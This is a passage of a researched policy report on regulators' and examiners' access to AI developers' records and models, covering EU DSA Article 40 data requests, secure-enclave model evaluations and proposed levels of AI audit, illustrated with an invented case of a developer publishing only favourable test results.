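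The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) contains the detailed rules. It addresses the data holder's conflict of interest by letting a platform suggest how researchers should get access but leaving the decision to the national regulator. The regulator can require a secure processing environment, whose operator must limit copying, give each researcher a separate login and keep records that an auditor can check. These conditions concern access, and none sets a test that results must pass, as a data centre does.

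A platform can ask the regulator to change a request because it does not have the data or access would create a serious vulnerability. If the platform claims a vulnerability, the regulator considers whether the platform has supported that claim, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the access conditions already prevent it. Commercial concerns may justify stricter conditions, but they do not automatically justify refusal. If the platform still objects, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator does not have to take part, and if mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands.

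These rules would suit the invented case well, but they have had little testing. The application website opened on 28 October 2025, and one team applied for TikTok data the same day. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that the Irish regulator rejected the request in February 2026, after about 80 working days, because it failed five of seven criteria. Two members of the team had earlier taken part in pilot discussions of how the procedure should work.

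National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission. They had approved none by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Weller also found the platforms' catalogues of available data highly superficial. Article 40 therefore shows that a law can take decisions about access away from the data holder, but it has not yet shown that researchers can get private data this way and publish something useful.

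The EU's Digital Services Act may soon matter for AI. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers can request data from listed services, including results from tests of new features before launch. They might therefore be able to ask for some of ChatGPT's test results, if those results bear on a risk to society in the EU. Article 40, which provides this access, is for research, so an investigation into missing safety runs would still need a different legal power.

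### Testing a model inside a secure enclave

A regulator might also want to repeat the hacking test itself. A secure enclave could let it do so without receiving the weights. The enclave is a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the owner of the machine cannot read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Once both sides have checked the fingerprint, the developer can send in the weights and the regulator can send in the test questions, knowing which program will use them.

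The nonprofit OpenMined tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the confidential material. The process took 28 minutes. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing the test and agreeing to run it. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot missed the main milestone because neither organisation used the enclave to protect anything confidential.

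In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that kept the model's weights secret from the evaluators and the test questions secret from Google. The main purpose was to keep the questions from Google, because a model that has trained on a test's questions can get an inflated score (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unused questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions.

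The evaluators still had to trust Google in several ways. Trask and colleagues report that some of the model's code was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect everything that ran in the enclave. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. The enclave also ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the fingerprint. This weakens the arrangement considerably for an investigation, because an enclave is supposed to protect its users from the computer's owner, and here the owner was also the company under test.

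The model's answers also left the enclave in the pilot. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them, whereas in the general design only combined scores reach the evaluator. The questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. A regulator that wanted to avoid receiving hazardous answers would need a program to grade them inside the enclave, and would need to know how often that program made mistakes.

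In the invented case, an enclave could help the regulator find out whether the model still exceeds the threshold. The regulator would not learn from it how many times the developer had run the test before, or why the developer published only two scores. The developer might also supply a safer version of the model than the one it sells, so the regulator would have to check that the two versions matched, for example by comparing their answers to the same questions.

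*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argued that OpenMined's software had made routine outside scrutiny feasible. The 2026 pilot is evidence that the computing is feasible, at least for a small model. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacles. A regulator with the power to set the terms could shorten the legal negotiations, but someone would still have to review the code.

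### Audit proposals and what they could detect

Others have already suggested borrowing methods for managing access to research data. *Beyond Release* (2025) mentions the Five Safes when discussing which outsiders should have deep access to AI systems, but only as an existing way to manage research access to data. The more detailed proposals come from work on auditing.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit by how much an auditor has to trust the company. They say the costs are very uncertain, and the dates are their estimates from January 2026.

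| Level | Length | What auditors could detect | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2 | Months | Carelessness and selective use of good results | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3 | Several years | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
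| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The developer in the invented case published only its good results. A level 2 audit might catch this, but a level 1 audit probably would not, because the auditors would largely accept what the company told them. If the developer had also deleted the logs of the bad runs, even a level 2 audit might not be enough, because its auditors assume the company is not actively deceiving them. An employee's report is valuable partly because it can direct examiners to something an affordable audit would miss.

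Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report among the first level 1 audits. METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 had some features of level 2, such as extended access and staff interviews. Levels 3 and 4 remain proposals and depend on technology such as logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities. At the lowest level, evaluators can only put questions to the model and read its answers. The middle level adds limited access to the model's internal workings and substantial information about it. The highest level gives full access to the model and comprehensive information. The scheme would help a regulator specify what it wants, but it describes access to a model, and the examiners in the invented case mainly need the developer's records.

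Time may be a greater constraint than access. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, and the UK institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That might be enough time to count the runs in a log, but examiners who suspected the log was incomplete would need much longer to compare it with computing bills and interview staff.
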